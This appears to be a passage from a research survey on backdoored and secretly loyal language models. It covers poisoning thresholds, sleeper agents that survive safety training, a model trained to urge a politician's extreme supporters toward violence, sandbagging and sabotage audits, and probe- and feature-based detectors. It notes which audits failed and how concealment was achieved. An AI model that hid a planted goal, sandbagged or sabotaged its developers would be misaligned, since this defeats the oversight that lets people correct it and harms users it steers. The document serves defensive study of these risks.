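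If the suspect model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)², and the pattern function fits the correct answers equally well, every weight in the model is within τ/3 of its true value. For τ = 0.3, the error limit is 0.0025 and weights can differ by at most 0.1. Real patterns then keep a weight of at least 0.2 and false ones reach at most 0.1, so the attacker can neither hide a real pattern nor add a false one. The defender reads the list of patterns from the suspect model, then re-estimates their weights from clean examples.

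Both methods rely on the correct answers having a simple structure. The paper also proves that if the answers have no structure at all, cleaning a model by querying it is no easier than learning from scratch. A defender can check a model's accuracy on a few random examples, but generally has to assume that the task has the right structure.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a defender can recognise a trigger when someone uses it. The researchers chose this question partly because the 2022 results show that inspecting a model in advance can fail. A bank could use such a defence to hold back one suspicious loan application without determining whether its model is backdoored.

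"Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation" defines the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses whichever function *f* suits them best from a given class, along with a distribution of inputs. A trigger *x*\* is then drawn randomly from that distribution, and the attacker replaces *f* with another function from the same class, *f*\*, which must disagree with *f* at *x*\* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could easily make the backdoor undetectable.

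Without limits on computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, because a backdoored function that differs from a normal one on so few inputs has to be a strange member of its class. The defender repeatedly learns a fresh function from small samples of the suspect one's behaviour and takes a majority vote on what the answer to the input should be. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger.

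With the constants in the proof and a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time if the backdoor affects one input in a million. If it affects one input in 10,000, the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so for them the theorem covers only backdoors that affect an extremely small fraction of inputs.

The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

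Decision trees show that a defence can be much faster than learning. A tree answers by following a path of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint. When all inputs are equally likely, a random input rarely reaches a very deep endpoint, but a backdoor that affects few inputs must involve such an endpoint, so the defender only has to check how deep the current input went. Nobody has a comparable check for language models. Christiano and colleagues most want researchers to look for this kind of defence because it uses how the model reached its answer.

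### Backdoors that enter through training data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers data-poisoning backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works on new inputs only if training learns the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way, a limit that the 2022 theorems don't impose.

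Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both did no better than chance, at about 50%. For three published attacks designed to evade detectors, average accuracy was 79–90% for attackers and 80–88% for defenders.

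The theorem helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger, so it doesn't show how to discover that a backdoor exists. An existing search method found good enough examples when the trigger followed a simple rule, but most attempts failed for the most complicated rule. The limit also constrains insiders less than outsiders, because every known cryptographic backdoor uses some route other than poisoned labels, such as the weights themselves, and an insider may have access to those routes.

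### Why a secret loyalty is a different problem

All these theorems are about backdoors for which every input either is a trigger or isn't. A secret loyalty can be broader and less sharply defined.

An undetectable backdoor can affect only a vanishing share of ordinary inputs, so an always-on loyalty is easier to detect in theory. If the purchasing assistant wrongly favours Tarn in one of every 200 ordinary purchases, a random sample of 1,000 purchases has a better than 99% chance of including at least one such case. But someone still has to recognise it. The tester in the mathematical definition can train clean models for comparison, because that counts as efficient in the formal sense. A school district can't train a frontier model, and if Tarn's desk is perfectly good, the purchase may not look wrong.

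The defensive theorems don't transfer easily to secret loyalties either. Cleaning a model requires the correct answers to have a known, simple structure, and nobody has identified one for good purchasing advice. The trigger-recognition game assumes that the model misbehaves on very few inputs, but a model with a secret loyalty could misbehave on many.

The theorems apply most closely to a loyalty that a password switches on. Cryptography might hide which password works, but the model would also need to contain information about what Tarn wants and a disposition to act on it. The theorems do not establish whether an auditor could find traces of that disposition in an ordinary language model, so only experiments can show how well real audits work.

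A developer also has evidence that the formal tester lacks, such as training code, access logs and records of who changed what. In the 2022 white-box theorems, the tester sees the training data but finds nothing wrong because the attacker tampered only with the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests that customers could supply those numbers themselves and demand proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger in their impossibility proof. Control of the training data and records may therefore matter more than a better test of the finished model, unless the insider controls those records too.

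### What each side learns from a proof

Mathematicians usually prove that no test can find a certain backdoor by describing how to build one, so an impossibility theorem can contain an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues thought their black-box method was simple enough that it "could be a practically-viable generic attack". It would be most useful against customers who can only query a model. It would be less useful to an insider planting a loyalty in a frontier language model, because it reverses a classifier's answers and doesn't give a model goals, and because colleagues who can read the weights might notice the tampering.

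The 2022 paper showed defenders that passing a black-box audit can't prove that a model has no backdoor, however many questions the auditors ask. This helps a government decide what access to demand from a supplier, and it doesn't depend on any particular audit having failed. The paper also called for research on neutralising backdoors without detecting them. Two of its four authors co-wrote *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* two years later.

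Defensive theorems can also help attackers. An insider can learn from Kaneko's result that poisoned labels can't provide cryptographic protection, and the paper's survey of earlier work lists methods that might. Those methods were already in print, though, and using them in a large language model remains impractical or untested. On this evidence, publishing the theorems has probably helped defenders more than people trying to plant secret loyalties. That could change if someone found a practical way to apply the white-box constructions to ordinary language models.

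## Experiments that train hidden behaviour into models

The theorems about undetectable backdoors mostly concern specially built networks, so they can't settle how hard it is to plant hidden behaviour in an ordinary language model, or how long it would last. Researchers have to run experiments to find out. Their papers may show an insider that hidden behaviour can be planted, how hard that is, how to do it and which tests miss it. Some papers also come with artefacts.

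### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave a later one, and trained others to respond to a fixed marker. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers; reinforcement learning, in which it gets higher scores for helpful and harmless answers; and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make it misbehave and penalise the misbehaviour.

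None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Vulnerabilities in the code increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by making a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so it stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety, because the misbehaviour disappears from the developers' tests while the backdoor stays in the model. Larger models were also more likely to keep their backdoors.

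Later work makes these results look less general. *Sleeper Agents* used Anthropic's Claude models, and *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat part of the experiment on open Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The replicators trained five models to answer with a fixed hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared, then tried to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly removed it from only one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates entirely or mostly stopped it in four.

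The replicators suspect that pirate talk took over on every input, including those with the trigger. When they trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so it had not been removed. The pirate training also reduced the models' general ability. The only backdoor that survived every removal attempt was in an 8-billion-weight model, which goes against the original finding about size. Whether a backdoor survived depended on seemingly minor choices in how it was inserted, and in several runs the backdoor faded and then returned during further training.

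An insider reading *Sleeper Agents* in early 2024 learned that a backdoor could outlast safety training, and that adversarial training in particular might help to hide it. The replication mainly adds information about how hard this is to achieve, most of it discouraging for an attacker. An insider who plants a backdoor midway through a model's development can't be confident that it will survive colleagues' later changes, unless the insider can test the finished model and try again. Defenders learn of a crude countermeasure that works fairly often, but they also get a reason to doubt that a backdoor is gone when it seems to have disappeared.

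### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Earlier research on poisoned pre-training data assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Since larger models train on more text, most attackers would be unable to poison enough of it to affect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained 36 models on an amount of text suited to their size, and another 36, with 600 million or 2 billion weights, on half or double that amount. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

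The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made hardly any difference. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

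The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already means noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the successful backdoors produced an increase of more than 200. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For the harmful requests, this held even when the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

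Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, though. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic safety training. They considered the existing evidence on this inconclusive, partly because the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were added after pre-training.

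Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor during pre-training that made an AI agent take a harmful action. The backdoor survived later clean training in models with up to 4 billion weights. In the largest model, one type of trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, while another did so on only 10.5%.

These findings are about how difficult the attack is, which matters more to outsiders than to insiders. An engineer who works on a company's training data could presumably add far more than 250 documents, but it helps the engineer to know that a small number may be enough, because a small number is easier to hide. A colleague who reads a random 1% of the documents would come across two or three of the 250 on average, compared with about 1,550 of the 155,000, and would still have to recognise them. The result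 also means that defenders can't assume large models are harder to poison. But nobody has shown that 250 documents can make a model loyal to anyone.

### The first secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger came closest to testing secret loyalties directly. They tried to make a model serve a particular principal under limited conditions, and tested whether black-box audits would detect it. They fine-tuned open Qwen models of three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour a politician whom the paper does not name. If a user has extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encourages the user to act, even if that means violence or sabotage. Otherwise it is supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

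The loyalty activated in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the 200 test conversations where it should have, from the smallest model to the largest. The margin of error is about six or seven percentage points, so model size made no visible difference. The loyalty wrongly activated in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet the conditions for it, and in at most 1% of those where the user supported a different politician. These counts come from an AI judge, which agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 sampled conversations. In the other five, the judge counted an activation where the human label did not, so the true activation rate is probably a little lower than 70%.

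For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-weight model to respond to one fixed phrase with another. This simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, although at one stage it also activated on 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger. The loyalty needed about 60,000 examples and activated only 70% of the time. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour.

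They then audited the models as if they knew less than they did. The table shows the five levels of knowledge they gave the auditor. The fixed techniques use prompts written in advance, while Petri, an open-source AI agent, holds whole conversations with the model and adapts as it goes.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection by fixed techniques | Audits by Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty did not activate |
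| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty did not activate |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this one | 0% | Loyalty did not activate |
| 4 | Level 2, plus who the principal is | 0–17%, depending on model and technique | Little difference from untrained models |
| 5 | Everything | 18% for the 7-billion-weight model | Loyalty activated in 40–50% of audits |

The auditor used five fixed techniques: asking the model outright about its loyalty, writing the start of a confession for it to finish, giving it a supposedly private scratchpad to plan in, removing the chat format so that it merely continued a text, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

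Each combination of model, technique and level got only 30 answers, so a single zero is weak evidence. A technique that works 10% of the time would still find nothing in about one of every 24 such sets. The zeros are stronger evidence together, because three models and five techniques produced 1,350 answers across the first three levels without one confirmed detection. Once the auditor knew the principal, 21 of 450 answers revealed the loyalty. The highest detection rate for any one combination, 17%, came from simply asking the 7-billion-weight model.

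Most of the fixed techniques ask a model to describe its loyalty, but a model may have a habit without being able to describe it. That could explain why knowing the activation condition didn't help. Models also often respond to leading questions by describing hidden objectives they don't have. An AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but only 71 passed a check by hand. Lamerton and Roger could discard the other 35, a third of the total, because they knew the right answer. A real auditor wouldn't know it and would have no such way to discard the false answers.

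Even an auditor who knew everything would have had trouble telling loyal models from ordinary ones. At level 5, people reading Petri's transcripts saw loyal behaviour in 8 to 10 of 20 audits of each loyal model, but also in 14 of 20 audits of the smallest model before any loyalty training. Ordinary models sometimes go along with extreme requests, so seeing a model help the politician's violent supporters is weak evidence that it was trained to be loyal.

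The auditor has to compare results for different principals. When the researchers included four other politicians in the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model, the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the fixed techniques, the rates were 18% for the real principal and 4–8% for the others. At level 4, where the auditor had to guess the activation condition, Petri found no clear difference.

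An auditor without inside knowledge would have to try every plausible principal with every plausible condition. This would take 50,000 conversations under Banerjee's guess of 25 high-priority principals, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive for even moderately long lists. A frontier company could probably pay for 50,000 automated conversations, but it could never be sure that the right condition was among its 100.

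The audits failed partly because the loyalty was unreliable. It activated in about 70% of the prepared test conversations but only 40–50% of Petri's conversations at level 5, where the auditor deliberately created the right conditions. Three other models, trained on more diluted data, activated in 55.5–64.5% of the test conversations but in only 3 of 300 Petri audits across all five levels. A loyalty that seldom activates in unfamiliar conditions is hard to find, but it is also of little use to its principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources and better data could make the loyalty more reliable, but their results don't show whether that would also make it easier to catch.

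### Finding the loyalty in the training data

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from the data for each of the three diluted models and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. They did not tell Haiku about politicians or loyalties.

| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among these | Poisoned ones expected in the sample |
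|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Poisoned conversations were about 6 to 11 times as common in the flagged set as in the full dataset. The counts are tiny, and the result at the lowest share depends on a single conversation. However, a developer needs only one good lead to start an investigation, and this check takes few resources.

Finding poisoned conversations would be much harder if they made up a smaller share of the data. Haiku wrongly gave the top rating to two clean conversations in each sample, or about 2%. If one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, a million conversations would contain 100 poisoned ones. A monitor that caught 40 of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would raise about 500 false alarms for every poisoned conversation it caught. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up a far smaller share of the training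 data than one in 10,000.

The difficulty of installing a loyalty helps the defender here. If an attacker needs 60,000 examples, they make up 6% of a million conversations, which is within the range that Lamerton and Roger tested. A more skilled attacker might need fewer, but nobody knows how many fewer. Other researchers have shown that innocuous-looking training data can transmit traits to a model, which could defeat this kind of monitoring altogether. Monitoring also protects a company only if the model trains on the data that the monitor checked, and an insider might be able to add data afterwards or tamper with the monitor.

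For an insider, the paper's most useful content is probably the list of audits that failed. The list's value is limited because Petri is public, so anyone planting a loyalty could run the same audits privately. The paper also shows that a narrow loyalty is possible, roughly how much more work it takes than a simple trigger, and that the training data is the riskiest place to leave traces. Its account of the training procedure would save an engineer some experimenting, but the paper doesn't cover running such training unnoticed inside a company.

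They also report no test of whether the loyalty would survive further safety training. Results for sleeper agents have been mixed, so it would be unwise to assume either outcome. An insider would have to add the loyalty late in development or hope that it lasts, and even after release the developer would normally keep updating the model.

### Whether anyone has built a broader loyalty

The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into a model is more flexible than a backdoor triggered by a password, because the model has to recognise a kind of user and a kind of intention, and it composes its own reply. In tests, the model gave the politician no special help when the user's intentions were not extreme, which shows both that the loyalty is well hidden and that it is narrow. A broadly loyal model would also have helped the politician in other ways, such as by slanting a summary of the news.

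Some models with hidden objectives come closer to having a general goal. Researchers at Anthropic trained a 70-billion-parameter model whose hidden objective carried over to new situations and withstood black-box tests. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses eight models that each pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. This suggests a planted goal can generalize beyond its training examples. However, a model can pursue such a goal without working out what an outside person or company wants.

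Several people have built loyal models since Lamerton and Roger published their results in May 2026. Much of this work came out of a weekend hackathon that Apart Research held in July. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes the event from a participant's point of view. xero91, in *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, released ten models from the hackathon, each with 1.5 billion weights and a narrow loyalty to an undisclosed principal. They are for testing whether a detector that works on one category of principal also works on others. These models are artefacts for insiders, but they are small, their loyalties are narrow, and they add little to what was already public.

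The closest thing to a broad loyalty is a similarly named set of toy models, *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*. Some were trained to prefer a brand of soft drink and others to believe that *Shrek* is the best film. The "broad" variants activate whenever a relevant topic comes up, but their action is fairly fixed, as with a purchasing assistant that puts Tarn at the top of every list. The model doesn't have to plan anything on the brand's behalf, and no published audit shows whether such a preference would be hard to detect.

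Nobody appears to have published a successful attempt at a loyalty that is broad in both its activation and its actions. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research stream at a training programme for AI safety researchers, still lists how broad each can be as an open question. In a comment on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon warned against reading too much into related results, since a model that subtly favours someone, or that imitates a famous person when prompted, is still far from one that reasons strategically about how to advance a principal's interests. 2vane's *LoyalLens* tries to measure a similar difference inside the model, by testing whether a principal is a reason for the model's actions or merely something it favours.

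It is also unclear how these results apply to frontier models, which are much larger than most of the models tested. Backdoors persisted more in larger models in *Sleeper Agents* and in the work of Hu and colleagues, but the most persistent one in the Llama replication was in a small model. The number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on model size, and neither did the activation rate of Lamerton and Roger's loyalty. These experiments measured different things, so their results don't strictly contradict one another, but an insider couldn't use them to predict how much work a frontier model would take.

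*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is right that people can already train open models to have loyalties that evade black-box audits, if "loyalties" means narrow and somewhat unreliable ones. The coup scenario requires a model that can identify opportunities its makers never listed and hold back when necessary. No published work shows an insider that such a model can be built, let alone how to build it. The absence of such work is weak evidence that the task is difficult, because hardly anyone had tried to build even a narrow loyalty before 2026, and anyone who built a broad one might have good reasons not to publish it.

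## Experiments that try to find hidden behaviour

Lamerton and Roger mostly failed to find a loyalty they had planted. Other researchers plant hidden behaviour to develop better ways of finding it, and their findings are the main benefit defenders get from published attacks. Some of these findings needed a method, model or dataset that someone else had released. Other findings came from a company that built its own test models and could have kept all the work private.

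### An audit with a known answer

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran a blind auditing game at Anthropic, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and other groups try to discover it. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scorers used in reinforcement learning rate highly, even when those ratings are mistaken, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it.

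Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. They could examine the model's weights and training data, and between them they used unusual prompts, searches of the data and a sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective. Because only one team worked under that restriction, its failure might reflect its skill or luck as much as its limited access.

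Anthropic trained its own model for the game, so it did not need anyone else's published model, and its auditors would have learned the same things if the paper had never come out. The paper gave outsiders the format of the game, several prompting techniques and, more worryingly, some ideas about how to stop a model from revealing its hidden objective. Some of this could have spread privately without the paper, because Samuel Marks co-wrote both the paper and two of the main follow-up studies.

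### Handing the audit to AI agents

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that chats with the suspect model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools to make sense of its internal activity. The agent solved the same game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time.

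The agent relied on the interpretability tools and the data search to win, which makes it more likely that limited access held back the fourth human team. However, Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so 42% is probably higher than it would score on an unfamiliar model. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models, but a person had to read the many transcripts it picked out.

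Results from one model are weak evidence of how well a tool works, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open Llama model with 70 billion weights in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, each in four models that differed in how they learned the behaviour and how they learned not to confess it. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

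| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Removing the chat format, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's records of its own conversations with the model | 30.9% |
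| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The prompting techniques resemble those that failed for Lamerton and Roger. They helped here only when a second AI model wrote a large variety of prompts, because the investigator used them poorly on its own. In two thirds of the runs where it could remove the chat format, it never tried doing so. Extra tools could even do harm, because models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

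Success also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group and 22.2% with the hardest. Removing the chat format worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour, presumably because these models readily wrote similar documents. For the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had practised only on the easy models would have badly overestimated how well the tools work.

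*AuditBench* can't show how often these methods would report hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 models had some and the investigator knew this. Allowing the investigator ten guesses also made success easier. The researchers tuned their tools on some of the secretly loyal models, so any success with those models would overstate how well the tools work on new ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues needed open Llama weights, published methods for planting behaviour, and the prompting techniques from the Anthropic game. A frontier company could have made similar models privately, and several of the researchers worked at one. University groups and government auditors would have found making them much harder, and they gain most from the release of all 56 models.

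### Games that the auditors lost

The UK AI Security Institute, with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game in which the auditors also had to avoid flagging models without hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were trained to sandbag, meaning to hide their ability on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any of the others was.

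After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and labelled all three honest models sandbaggers. They were then allowed to train the models, and after another 80 hours they classified two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger. In an earlier practice round, where the other side made little effort to fool them, simple methods mostly worked, though the auditors still missed one sandbagger.

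The auditors' most useful technique was to train a model on one correct answer to the kind of question it was failing, which restored the full performance of every sandbagger. As with the mathematical defences that clean a model without inspecting it, removal was easier than detection, because some honest models also improved and could be mistaken for sandbaggers. Training on other tasks did not work, which is discouraging for secret loyalties, because an auditor may not know which task to correct or what an impartial answer would be.

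The game took its format from Anthropic's and based its sandbagging models on published work about models that perform badly unless they receive a password, which saved the trainers some effort. The auditors' failure is probably the most useful result for defenders, because without it a government that relied on similar audits would have learned much later that skilled people with weeks to work could do worse than chance.

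Anthropic's auditors did better against models that did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work. They mixed these with two benign versions and gave a human auditor about 2,100 conversations that Petri had held with the models. Within two hours, the auditor had classified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs.

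The AI agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, including explicit statements of an intention to sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the agent averaged its scores over thousands of transcripts and summarised them. A person found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An auditor searching for a loyalty that rarely shows itself should therefore examine the worst cases rather than the average.

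Treutlein and colleagues built the saboteurs from records of how Anthropic's staff use Claude. An outsider could not have done this, and the work did not require any published attack. An AI company can therefore test its own audits in private, but its customers and regulators will see the results only if it publishes them.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model that gives innocent answers might still process a triggered request differently from an ordinary one. Activations are the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. At each layer, they form a long list, *h*, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

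A linear probe looks for a direction in that space that separates two kinds of activity. In its simplest form, the researcher records activations for examples of good and bad behaviour and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = mean(*h* for bad examples) − mean(*h* for good examples).

The score for a new input is the product *h* · *v*, and a high enough score sets off an alarm. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) tried this on the sleeper agents that Anthropic had built earlier that year. They made the examples without using the trigger, by pairing general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answers "yes" and "no".

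Anthropic measured the probes' accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The probes scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The experiment could not have been done without the sleeper agents, but these were Anthropic's own models, so the company would have had the probes even if *Sleeper Agents* had stayed unpublished. Publication let other people check whether the result was general.

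So far, these probes look less general than those figures suggest. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built probes of the same sort for six open models with different backdoors in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, and AUROC ranged from about 0.40 to 0.74. Many of the backdoors caused fairly mundane behaviour, such as mislabelling a sentence's sentiment, so a probe for dangerous behaviour may have had little to detect. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them.

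Researchers can also use a probe's direction to steer a model, by adding it to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model runs. If the direction controls a backdoor, subtracting it should switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, using the six questions from Anthropic's probe work. Steering along the probe's direction worked no better than steering along random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but somebody who has downloaded a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger.

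This does not show that the 2024 probes failed to detect anything, because a direction can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that adding their probe's direction produced the bad behaviour on 99–100% of clean prompts for three of the backdoors, but subtracting it never reduced a backdoor's success by more than 44%.

### Features that different backdoors share

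Sparse autoencoders divide a model's activations, *h*, into finer parts. An encoder turns *h* into a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder reconstructs *h* from *z*. Researchers call the entries in *z* features. Because only a few features are active at a time, each one often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as criticism of government.

In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders helped in some cases but gave little benefit overall. One behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. For one group of models, the investigator identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which drew attention to features about regulation. Prompting methods that needed fewer resources found it in 15 of 16.

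Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether different backdoors use the same features. They gave identical triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, then measured the average change in each feature *i*:

Δᵢ = mean(*zᵢ* in the backdoored model) − mean(*zᵢ* in the clean model).

They did this for three backdoors in a model with 8 billion weights and kept the ten features that changed most for each. Five features appeared in at least two of the three sets. They then suppressed these features in models with four other backdoors. One feature cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of a backdoor for giving harmful advice by 79%, though neither backdoor had been used to choose it. For a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, the best reduction was 42%.

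They also trained a detector on the features of a single backdoor and applied it unchanged to others:

| Model | Detector based on features (AUROC) | Best single feature | Better of two probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
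| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

At a score of 0.60, the detector ranks a clean prompt above a triggered one in 40% of pairs, and at 0.81 it still does so in 19%. The best single feature usually did better, but an auditor facing an unknown backdoor would have trouble picking that feature in advance. The detector can also react only after seeing a triggered prompt, so it works more like monitoring a running model than inspecting one before release. If a loyalty is always active, there are no clean prompts to use for comparison.

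Mahmoud and colleagues used attacks that were already public and open autoencoders trained by other groups. Publication probably made a real difference here, because researchers need a varied collection of backdoors to claim that backdoors have something in common. Attacks that several groups invented for different purposes are better evidence for that claim than seven variations on one laboratory's idea. A company working alone could have found features common to its own backdoors without learning whether anyone else's backdoors used them.

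### Scanners for open-weight models

People who download a model usually receive its weights but not its training data. If they also have the base model it was fine-tuned from, they can compare the two. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes analysing the difference between the two sets of weights to find behaviour added in fine-tuning, without using the fine-tuning data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, before and after fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had built for the purpose, including backdoored ones.

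This comparison is more practical for a company, which can keep copies of its model from every stage of development, than for a customer, who may have only the finished version. The earlier copy must also be free of the secret loyalty. If an insider planted it before the company saved that copy, both versions contain the loyalty and comparing them will not reveal it.

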